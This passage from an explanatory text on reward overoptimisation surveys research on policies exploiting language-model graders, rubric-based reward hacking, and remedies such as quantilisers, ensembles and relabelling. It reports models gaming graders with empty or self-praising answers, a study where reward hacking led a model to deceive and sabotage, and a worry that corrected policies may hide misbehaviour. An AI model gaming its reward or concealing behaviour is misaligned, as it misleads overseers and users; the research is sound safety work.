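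A search can find such worlds without a malicious AI. If the AI could design them, they are possible futures, and a search through all possible futures would eventually reach them. Armstrong also describes marketing worlds, which are as good as possible at impressing inspectors but contain no deliberately hidden evil. He compares a world of independent, happy people with a world of human-like puppets that always act happy. The puppets would probably score higher on any test of apparent happiness, because their controller can make them do whatever the test rewards.

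Armstrong therefore recommends a narrower search. One option is to set a standard for an acceptable world and choose at random from the worlds that meet it, since siren and marketing worlds should be rare among them. Another is to compare only the futures that follow from, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions. That leaves about 33.6 million worlds, which is probably too few to include a siren world, as long as none of the decisions switches on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval.

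Armstrong used invented frequencies to show how large a search should be. Suppose that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10¹⁰¹ worlds contains about ten acceptable ones on average and almost certainly no sirens. A sample of 10¹²¹ contains about ten sirens, and one of them will get the highest rating. An intermediate sample size is best, as in the best-of-*n* example. A commenter suggested taking the first world that passes inspection, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. With these frequencies, the chance that the first world to pass is a siren is about one in 10²⁰.

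Another commenter doubted that the highest-rated world would be worse than a random acceptable one. The most impressive world is unlikely to be the best, but if impressiveness and true value are unrelated among acceptable worlds, choosing it is no worse on average than choosing at random. The commenter also suspected that the case for "realistic" worlds relies on an unstated advantage, which is that people act on their values, so the futures they might plausibly bring about are already better than most.

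As in the earlier statistical examples, the answer depends on whether large errors tend to occur where value is low. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval rose while correctness barely changed, which looks more like the commenter's case. The robot hand example fits Armstrong's case, because a hand hovering in front of an object can't be holding it.

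## Language models as graders of other language models

Developers often have a language model, rather than people, judge the answers of the policy they are training. This model, the grader, reads a question and an answer, usually along with a rubric (a list of written criteria) or a correct solution, and its verdict becomes the reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such graders often agree with people more than 80% of the time. As with other reward models, agreement may be lower on the answers that the policy finds during training.

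### A written standard instead of a learned one

The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned their standard from comparisons and output a single number. A grader gets its standard as text. If a problem has a known solution, the grader compares the answer with it and replies yes or no, for a reward of 1 or 0. For open questions in fields such as medicine, developers use a rubric made for the particular question. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a single call to the grader checks every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies:

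$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $s_k$ is 1 if the grader considers it satisfied and 0 otherwise.

This score always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero or scale. Developers can see which criteria earned the reward, and they can change the standard by editing a sentence instead of collecting new comparisons. But how the grader interprets that sentence still depends on its training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy then optimises another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and biases about wording.

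### Telling the failures apart with a rubric

With a rubric, the label L is the score an answer would get if someone applied the written criteria correctly. If the rubric omits something that matters, even a perfect grader will overrate some answers, which is a specification failure. If the grader gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, that is a robustness failure.

Suppose a patient on blood thinners asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A rubric might give an answer 5 points for warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for naming a safer painkiller and 2 for advising the patient to ask a pharmacist.

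| Answer | V | L | S | Specification error | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding and mentions the pharmacist | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets all three criteria, then calls a full dose safe | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Says that medicines can interact and mentions the pharmacist | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

The second answer contradicts itself on the most important point, but the rubric has no criterion for contradictions. In the third, the grader mistakes a general remark about interactions for the specific warning. The relabelling check here, a careful second reading with the same rubric, would lower the third answer's score to 2 and leave the second at 10.

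The developer could add a criterion against contradictions, but the first answer would overtake the second only if that criterion were worth more than 3 points, or about 23% of the new total. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria that require the grader to verify correctness, including the absence of contradictions, carried only 3.6% of the weight.

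A language model that writes a rubric directly from the question is likely to omit criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so adding a false statement does not lower the score.

Even with a written rubric, people can disagree about what L should be. Mahmoud and colleagues told their graders that if a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", an answer doesn't have to contain all of them. Without that instruction, two careful readers could disagree about whether an answer with one example deserves credit, and so about whether the grader made an error.

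### Credit for answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues found an extreme robustness failure when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to write very short answers that announced a solution without giving one, and the grader kept rewarding them. They then tested ten answers without content, some just a punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. On one set covering many subjects, two open models with about 70 billion parameters accepted 66% and 51% of these answers on average. GPT-4o accepted 10%, and two other commercial models accepted less than 1%. The graders were given the correct solutions, so they accepted these answers because they misapplied their instructions.

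Retraining largely removed the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two graders trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the empty answers, though on one set of questions the larger grader still accepted some of them about 5% of the time. The smaller grader's agreement with human verdicts remained high. None of the ten empty answers used in the test was in the new training data, so the correction generalised to some extent. But rejecting a fixed list of answers is a weaker result than resisting a new search, and new searches repeatedly defeated the retrained versions of KataGo.

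Longer answers can earn undeserved credit by including claims that they are correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used keyword matching to find answers containing claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric. Their average rubric score was 0.83, but it fell to 0.42 when a language model regraded them with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone. At one stage of training, all eight answers received full rubric credit on 41% of prompts, so the score could no longer rank those answers.

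### Training against a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this kind of error grows during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts never affected training. The difference between the grader's verdicts and the panel's therefore estimates the robustness error S − L.

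Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Questions | Grader | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Scientific | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
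| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Scientific | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. In the medical setting, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credit, so the effect was not limited to a small policy.

A rise in new credit is more informative than its level, because a grader that switches inconsistently between yes and no also produces new credit. *Rubric Dropout* similarly treats a widening gap between two judges, rather than the gap's size, as the sign of exploitation, because a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap widen.

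The panel is a substitute for experts, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. On an agreement score where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medical answers and 75 on scientific ones. These results support ranking GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini as a grader. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The comparison also used different rubrics and answers from those in the training experiment.

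HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provided a further check, although a language model applied those rubrics too. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader scored 0.316 at step 450.

In 36% of 53,447 cases where a grader gave undeserved credit, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer had implied or left out, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer on the same general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but their errors fell into these categories in nearly the same proportions, which is a concern if several systems rely on similar graders.

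Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. On medical questions, even the original policy scored about 0.75 with the panel when given the rubric, compared with 0.25 without it, so the sampled answers were a fairly good target. As the policy learned to write such answers without the rubric, the difference in probability shrank. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak grader's reward did not indicate when to stop training.

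### Better grading of an incomplete rubric

A more accurate grader doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubrics. After the medical run with the strong grader, a panel of three models using the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse than the original.

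| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain, such as particular facts or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% on errors and other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of criteria they met for what to include rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met for what to avoid fell slightly.

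These results fit a specification failure, but even the judges without rubrics had instructions. They were instructed to rate conciseness, to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, and to judge factual correctness by the number of false claims. Meeting more of the content criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a higher share of false claims, so the trained policy could lose marks for accuracy just by making more claims. Counting false claims may be the right standard for medical advice, but it is still a choice, and no people compared the complete answers.

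Mahmoud and colleagues found a smaller decline on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The difference probably comes from the questions themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, but those can't explain the smaller fall in this rating, because the policy never trained on them and the judges who gave the rating didn't see them. Each setting had only one training run, and nobody has yet tested whether shifting weight towards errors would prevent the decline.

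### Which biases a policy finds first

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a grader with a known bias so that they could observe exploitation from its beginning. One judge scored each answer by its rubric. A second judge checked for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and added 0.5 to the reward if it found the feature. If we treat the first judge's score as L, the bonus is a robustness error of known size.

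Researchers trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on two datasets, using four biases for each dataset and one bias per run. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The original policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench. It scored 47.4 after training without an added bias and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The policy found some biases much sooner than others. On the instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting the preference for particular words around step 116, for a required format around step 301 and for self-praise around step 478. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was much less common in successful answers. Training that reinforces good answers also reinforces features that tend to accompany them, so a policy can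 start exploiting a bias towards such features while it is still improving. The second dataset showed the same pattern, but six runs are too few to rule out other explanations. A feature's rarity may also matter, and the researchers suspect it explains why the policy never exploited the bias in two runs.

### Changing weights, selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

A developer can also optimise against a grader without training the policy, either by best-of-n or with a program that repeatedly rewrites the policy's instructions and keeps the versions that score well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these two methods with changing the policy's weights. It cites a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate on one of the grader's tests from 23% to 80%. The rewriting had added vocabulary that the grader favoured, but the system identified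 defects no more precisely than before.

Wahi uses a calculation for a policy with five possible outputs to argue against ranking the methods by how far they can move a policy from its starting point.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
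| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both scorers have a maximum error of 0.9, but A's is on the rarest output, *e*, and B's is on the most common, *a*. A policy that always produces *e* has a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the starting policy, compared with 0.7 nats for one that always produces *a*. Best-of-n needs about 460 candidates to have a 90% chance of finding *e*. Under scorer B, it selects *a* in 94% of cases with only four candidates.

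Wahi represents training the weights with a formula that can shift probability freely among the five outputs. His formula for prompts can shift probability only along one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. The starting policy's average true reward is 0.31.

| Method | True reward under scorer A | True reward under scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls as optimisation increases |
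| Selecting outputs | Rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Falls as optimisation increases |
| Rewriting prompts | 0.60 at the largest budget | 0.04 at the largest budget |

The limits on the prompt method keep it from reaching the distant error but not the nearby one. The direction in which a policy moves also matters, as well as its distance from the starting policy. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy 0.28 nats away produces the overrated output less often than the starting policy does, while one 0.013 nats away produces it more often.

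A limit on KL divergence still achieves something. If a scorer's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, a policy at divergence *d* can raise the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{d/2}$$

above its starting level. With *M* = 1 and *d* = 0.02, the increase can't exceed 0.1. Rubric scores have a fixed range, so if true quality is on the same scale, the errors are bounded too. This rules out the construction of Kwa and colleagues, which relies on rare, enormous errors. But the formula limits only the increase. Scorer B already overrates the starting policy by 0.44 on average, and no limit on distance removes that.

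Wahi did no new experiments with language models, and a real prompt may not behave like his formula. A one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour drastically, so limiting the number of edits to a prompt doesn't necessarily limit KL divergence. His example disproves a general ranking of the three methods by distance, but it doesn't show which is riskiest in practice.

### Misbehaviour beyond the graded task

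Learning to exploit a grader may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which a model that had learned to trick its reward system went on to deceive and sabotage. The researchers deliberately induced reward hacking by giving the model hints about how to manipulate rewards before training it on programming tasks, so the experiment shows that exploitation can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary training. More recently, OpenAI reported that training checkpoints of several frontier models, which had not been set up to hack rewards, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without special prompting. Such reasoning is not itself misbehaviour, but it could help a model find a grader's errors deliberately rather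 than by trial and error. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its tests before release had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

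## Which remedies repair which failure

A developer whose policy has begun to exploit its reward model can search less, mark down doubtful scores, collect new labels or find better judges. These remedies act on different parts of the total error S − V, so which one to use depends on the result of the relabelling check.

| Remedy | Robustness error (S − L) | Specification error (L − V) | Main cost |
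|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on search | The search reaches fewer large errors | The same | Part of the gain from search |
| Ensembles | Averages out errors that the models don't share | No effect | Several models to train and run |
| Penalties for unfamiliar outcomes | Lowers scores where the model is guessing | Helps only if flawed outcomes look unfamiliar | Good outcomes that look unusual |
| New labels on the optimiser's outputs | Corrects errors that the search has found | No effect | Labelling in every round |
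| Better judges | No effect until the reward model learns from them | Corrects the old judges' mistakes | Slower, more expensive labels |

### Stopping early and KL budgets

In the best-of-n example, the average value peaked near 300 candidates. A developer who stopped there would have avoided most of the damage without knowing whether raters shared the reward model's mistakes. A KL budget limits the damage in reinforcement learning in the same way, by capping how far the policy can move from its starting point. The KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested also worked like early stopping.

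The developer still has to decide where to stop, and the reward model's score can't guide that choice because it keeps rising. A tight limit also excludes good answers along with bad ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make this criticism of a 2025 method by Audrey Huang and colleagues, which Block helped develop. The method keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the starting policy's. Its results did not get worse as more candidates were drawn, but it struggled to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

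### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Her alternative to such a maximiser is a quantiliser, which ranks the starting policy's possible outputs by score and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*. In practice, a program could draw 1,000 candidates and pick one of the ten best at random, so *q* is 1%.

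A quantiliser never makes an outcome more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If *h*(*x*) is the harm that outcome *x* does, and *h* is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[h] = \sum_x \pi_q(x)\,h(x) \;\leq\; \sum_x \frac{\pi_{init}(x)}{q}\,h(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{init}[h]$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the starting policy. The bound covers kinds of harm the designers never thought of, and it holds whether the raters or the reward model made the mistake, because neither L nor S appears in it.

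The earlier numerical example, in which one candidate in 10,000 has a score of 10 and a value of −5, gives these results.

| Fraction q | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of choosing an over-scored state | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 100% | −5.0 |

Best-of-300 has almost the same KL divergence as the quantiliser with a *q* of 1%, and the same average value. But it chooses an over-scored state 3% of the time instead of 1%, because it concentrates on the highest scores, while the quantiliser spreads its choices evenly over the top 1%.

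The guarantee depends on how safe the starting policy is. If that policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with a *q* of 1% could cause one in every 10,000. This hundredfold increase compounds if a program quantilises each step of a plan separately. Over ten steps, it could make a harmful sequence 100¹⁰ times as likely, so the program should choose among whole plans. A quantiliser will also almost never find an excellent outcome that the starting policy would produce once in a billion tries.

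Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) compares quantilising with its two extremes, imitating the starting policy and maximising the score. According to the abstract, quantilising has the best guaranteed performance if the starting behaviour is adequate and the score overestimates performance. If the score underestimates performance, one of the extremes does better. Over-scored states are by definition cases of overestimation, but a developer may not know in advance whether a reward model will overestimate or underestimate performance.

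### What disagreement between models reveals

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same outcome. The developer can use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises tests of ensembles that Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues ran in 2023. Ensembles often reduced overoptimisation, and they worked better when their members already differed before learning to predict rewards. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that every member shared, which a policy could still exploit.

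Specification errors always belong to this shared part. Suppose two models with scores $S_1$ and $S_2$ learned from the same label source. Their disagreement about an outcome is

$$S_1 - S_2 = (S_1 - L) - (S_2 - L)$$

The label source's rating L, including any mistake in it, cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Disagreement between models can therefore reveal only robustness errors that differ between them, so it was unlikely to expose the hovering robot hand. The three classifiers that agreed about implausible molecules probably shared a robustness error, since they all used the same fingerprint.

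Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging helps. Suppose each of *J* models has an error made up of a shared part *c* and an independent part *u*. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the models' scores around their average. Take four models with no shared error and independent errors of variance 4. Their average has an error variance of 1, and their expected disagreement is 3. Four other models might share a single error of variance 1 and have no errors of their own. Their average also has an error variance of 1, but they never disagree. If the errors are normally distributed, a search can exploit both ensembles equally, and only the first gives a warning.

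A developer cannot calculate the error that reward models share from their scores alone. If four models each give an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or all four may overrate it by 6. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence about the answer's quality.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, an ensemble of four models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging four independent models would halve a single model's typical error, but this ensemble would reduce it by only about 18%.

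They also tested every combination of five models on 120 school mathematics questions, with up to 32 candidate answers each. The ensemble of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced the overstatement in the chosen answer's score by more, about 0.11 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. With 32 candidates, the five-model average still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the questions, 27 percentage points below a perfect judge. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The policy that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the figures may not hold for stronger policies.

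Outside evidence is hard to get for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges, both kept out of the ensembles, as possible measures of true quality. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics questions, which already have an answer key, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' own remedy uses one reward model and lowers its score for answers unlike those it usually sees. A small second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features from the text of an answer, and it trains only on ordinary answers from the policy. It predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and its squared error *u* becomes a penalty:

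$$\text{adjusted score} = S - \lambda u$$

This needs no new human judgements. Yu and colleagues trained the second network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and used it to choose among up to 512 candidate answers from a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table gives accuracy at the best number of candidates and at 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
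|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty alone prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard but a little less than half of it on MATH-500. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. The reward model was so poor on those sets that the penalty helped mostly by overriding its scores.

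Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt for the mathematics questions asked for the final number after a particular marker, and typical answers used this format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that did not use it near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved that answer down to 996th.

Larger versions of the second network reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error but gave slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger versions also predicting the features of unusual answers well. The choice of features also mattered. When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead, accuracy with 512 candidates was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features at the same penalty strength.

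A penalty for unfamiliarity reduces robustness errors, because those tend to be largest far from the training data. It reduces specification errors only by accident. An answer that flatters the user may closely resemble the training data, so it would receive almost no penalty. The penalty would also lower the score of an excellent answer of a new kind, as it might have done with AlphaGo's move 37.

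### Testing the top of the score range

A developer who has some answers of known quality can measure where best-of-n starts to fail. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, sort the candidates for each question by score and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true value at rank *u*, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The average value of the winner among *n* candidates is then

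$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. If *Q* rises all the way to the top, extra candidates never hurt on average. If *Q* turns down near the top, the closer the turn is to the top, the larger *n* must be before extra candidates hurt. A bad region that covers the top 0.01% of ranks has little effect until *n* reaches the thousands.

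The diagnostic compares the average true value of the top-scoring answers with the average over all answers. A negative difference means that the top-scoring answers are worse, on average, than randomly chosen ones. The developer then uses half of the questions to choose a cap on *n* and the other half to check whether the cap helps.

Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. Six of the 65 combinations had a negative difference, and all six involved programming. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other models, choosing by score was always less accurate than taking a single answer, and the loss at 32 candidates ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. The caps recovered about 9 points on average in the six failing combinations, but less than 1 point on average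 over all 65.

A gentler rule, which chooses at random but favours high-ranking answers, recovered nearly as much as the caps. A standard measure, how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, predicted where a cap would help about as well as the diagnostic did. The diagnostic has the advantage of connecting the failure to particular values of *n*. Without known outcomes, the shape of the score distribution was a poor predictor of where a cap would help.

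These failures were rarer than Yu and colleagues' results suggest. On GSM8K and MATH-500, Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported decline with up to 256 candidates for any of four reward models that saw both question and answer. The two papers used different policies and mostly different reward models, so a developer can't assume that either result holds for a new combination of policy and reward model.

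Passing a test at one search size doesn't show that a larger search will work. In the numerical example, the average value of the top 1% is still well above the overall average, although best-of-10,000 does badly. Which error the diagnostic measures also depends on who supplied the known outcomes. Gui and colleagues used verified answers, so they measured the total error S − V. With ratings from the original raters, they would have measured only the robustness error.

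### New labels on the optimiser's own outputs

All of these methods leave the reward model unchanged. Developers can instead collect judgements on the answers the search has found, retrain the reward model on them and continue the search. The new labels come from the region the optimiser has moved into.

Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which the gold score at distance *d* is *d*(α − β ln *d*). Suppose that developers split the distance into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. Each round covers *d*/*k* and gains (*d*/*k*)(α − β ln(*d*/*k*)), so the total is

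$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The new labels therefore add βd ln *k* to the gold score. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4 from the earlier illustration, the gold score from one round of training peaks at 1.8, at a distance of 4.5. Splitting the same distance into four rounds would raise the score to 4.3. A second gain of that size would take 16 rounds in total, because the benefit grows with the logarithm of *k*.

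The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy. It also assumes that the distances of successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds, which limits how large *k* can be, and left testing both assumptions to later work. More rounds don't help with the errors behind the α term, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as the ordinary statistical effect of choosing by a noisy score.

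Christiano and colleagues succeeded with labels collected during training, which supports the general idea but doesn't test the formula. In the successive attacks on KataGo, corrections for one kind of ring often failed against the next, which casts some doubt on the assumption that β stays constant.

The gold score in the formula is the label source's rating L, so new labels let the policy optimise further for whatever the label source approves. For example, a search might choose among the padded answer and the answer with a hidden flaw from the first section, and an honest answer that deserves its score of 7. Before relabelling, the padded answer wins with a score of 9. Afterwards it scores 2, and the flawed answer wins because raters still give it an 8. The winner's intended value is 2 in both cases. Relabelling has removed the robustness error, but the search now exploits the specification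 error.

### Better judges

Specification errors shrink only if the labels improve. Sometimes the same people can judge better under better conditions, like the raters who could judge the robot hand's depth once OpenAI had drawn lines in the picture. More time also helps, as does a tool that runs a program on many tests instead of two. The developer then has to relabel the answers that fooled the judges before, because the reward model will otherwise keep learning the same mistake from the old labels.

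People may need help from other models to evaluate harder tasks. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train assistants on easier tasks and use them to evaluate outputs on harder ones. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because the judgements are supposed to improve as the system being evaluated becomes more capable.

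Adam Gleave, who worked on the attack on KataGo, points out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that an assistant is also a learned model with errors. Scalable oversight can protect people against tricks that would fool them alone, but not against an output that also fools the assistant. Giving a human judge an assistant therefore reduces one specification error but may introduce another, which starts as a robustness failure in the assistant.

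### Do reward models have to withstand adversaries?

Gleave argues more broadly that most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on helper models to train the main system or check its work. He knows of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that has withstood a well-resourced attack. For image classifiers, the best method with a proven guarantee had 77.8% accuracy under tiny alterations, while the best ordinary classifier reached 91% on unaltered pictures. Slightly larger alterations, still invisible to people, reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 54.6%. Superhuman ability doesn't seem to solve the problem either, since KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level and is still vulnerable to attack.

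Gleave rates the danger by how capable the main system is of exploiting a helper and how strongly its training pushes it to do so. A learned reward model is among the most exposed helpers, because training rewards the main system for exploiting any error that raises its score. Imitating human examples is less risky but limits the system to roughly human performance. A tool that only inspects the finished system is also safer, unless developers keep adjusting the system until it passes. In 2023, Gleave gave his personal estimates of a 20% chance that robustness to attack would be solved before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

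A commenter on his post accepts that reward models are easy to exploit but denies that they have to withstand every attack. The commenter argues that training only needs a reward model that is right on average about what the current policy does, and that each round of human labels has to support only a little more optimisation before the next. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more labels. Larger models tend to learn more from each label, and companies have a commercial reason to fix a policy that exploits its reward, so the problem should get easier. The commenter adds that the human labellers do have to withstand a policy trained to impress them, but treats that as a separate problem.

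Gleave agreed up to a point, but worried that the number of labels could become unmanageable if people have to correct most errors one by one. He expected this to matter more once training has to teach abilities that no human example contains, because that takes much more optimisation than bringing out what a model can already do. He also worried that a policy rewarded for bad behaviour before it is corrected may respond to the correction by hiding the behaviour better. His critic thought such errors would make the system less useful but do no harm.

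The critic first suggested that DPO should remove the problem because it has no separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the problem would persist in a hidden form and suggested an experiment like Gao and colleagues'. Rafailov and colleagues ran one in 2024 and found the same rise and fall, which confirmed his suspicion.

The Go results support Gleave on how far corrections generalise, but they set a harder test than the reply needs to pass. The adversaries could train indefinitely against a frozen network, whereas a developer who frequently relabels changes the reward model before the policy has fully exploited it. Christiano and colleagues' results support the reply, but they come from simple policies whose behaviour people could easily judge.

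An experiment with a gold model could settle how much labelling is needed. Researchers would have the gold model label fresh outputs in every round and count the comparisons needed for each further gain in the gold score, using larger policies and greater distances from the starting point. If the count stays flat or falls, the reply is right that frequent labelling is enough. If it climbs steeply, reward models need to become much more robust, or developers need to optimise less. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a baseline. A gain that falls further below βd ln *k* with each added round would suggest that the later reward models are easier to exploit than the first.

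Testing Gleave's other worry requires a different comparison, which he outlined. After each correction to the reward model, one copy of the policy would simply continue training. A second copy would return to the last checkpoint before the mistake and retrain with the corrected reward model, discarding what it learned from the wrong reward. If both copies later behave alike in situations where the reward model can't score their behavior, the critic is right that the mistakes did no lasting harm. If the first copy misbehaves more often there, developers would have to prevent reward errors from the start or use the slower method of retraining from the checkpoint.

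## How one system's failure reaches others

Gleave and his critic argued about one reward model and the policy trained against it. Deployed learned systems also take one another's outputs as input, train on one another's evaluations and compete. As a result, a state that one system scores too highly can cause a failure in another system that nobody was optimising.

### Four routes between systems

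When one system optimises its output, it can produce inputs unlike those a second system was trained on. Suppose a generator exploits an activity predictor by proposing molecules with long chains of sulphur atoms, and a toxicity predictor then screens them. The toxicity predictor learned from molecules that chemists had made, so these molecules are a distribution shift for it, even though the search never used its scores. If it happens to rate a poisonous molecule as safe, that molecule passes both predictors.

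Verdicts can also become training labels. If a developer has one reward model label the data for a second one, the second model's label source is the first model's score, so $L_2 = S_1$ and

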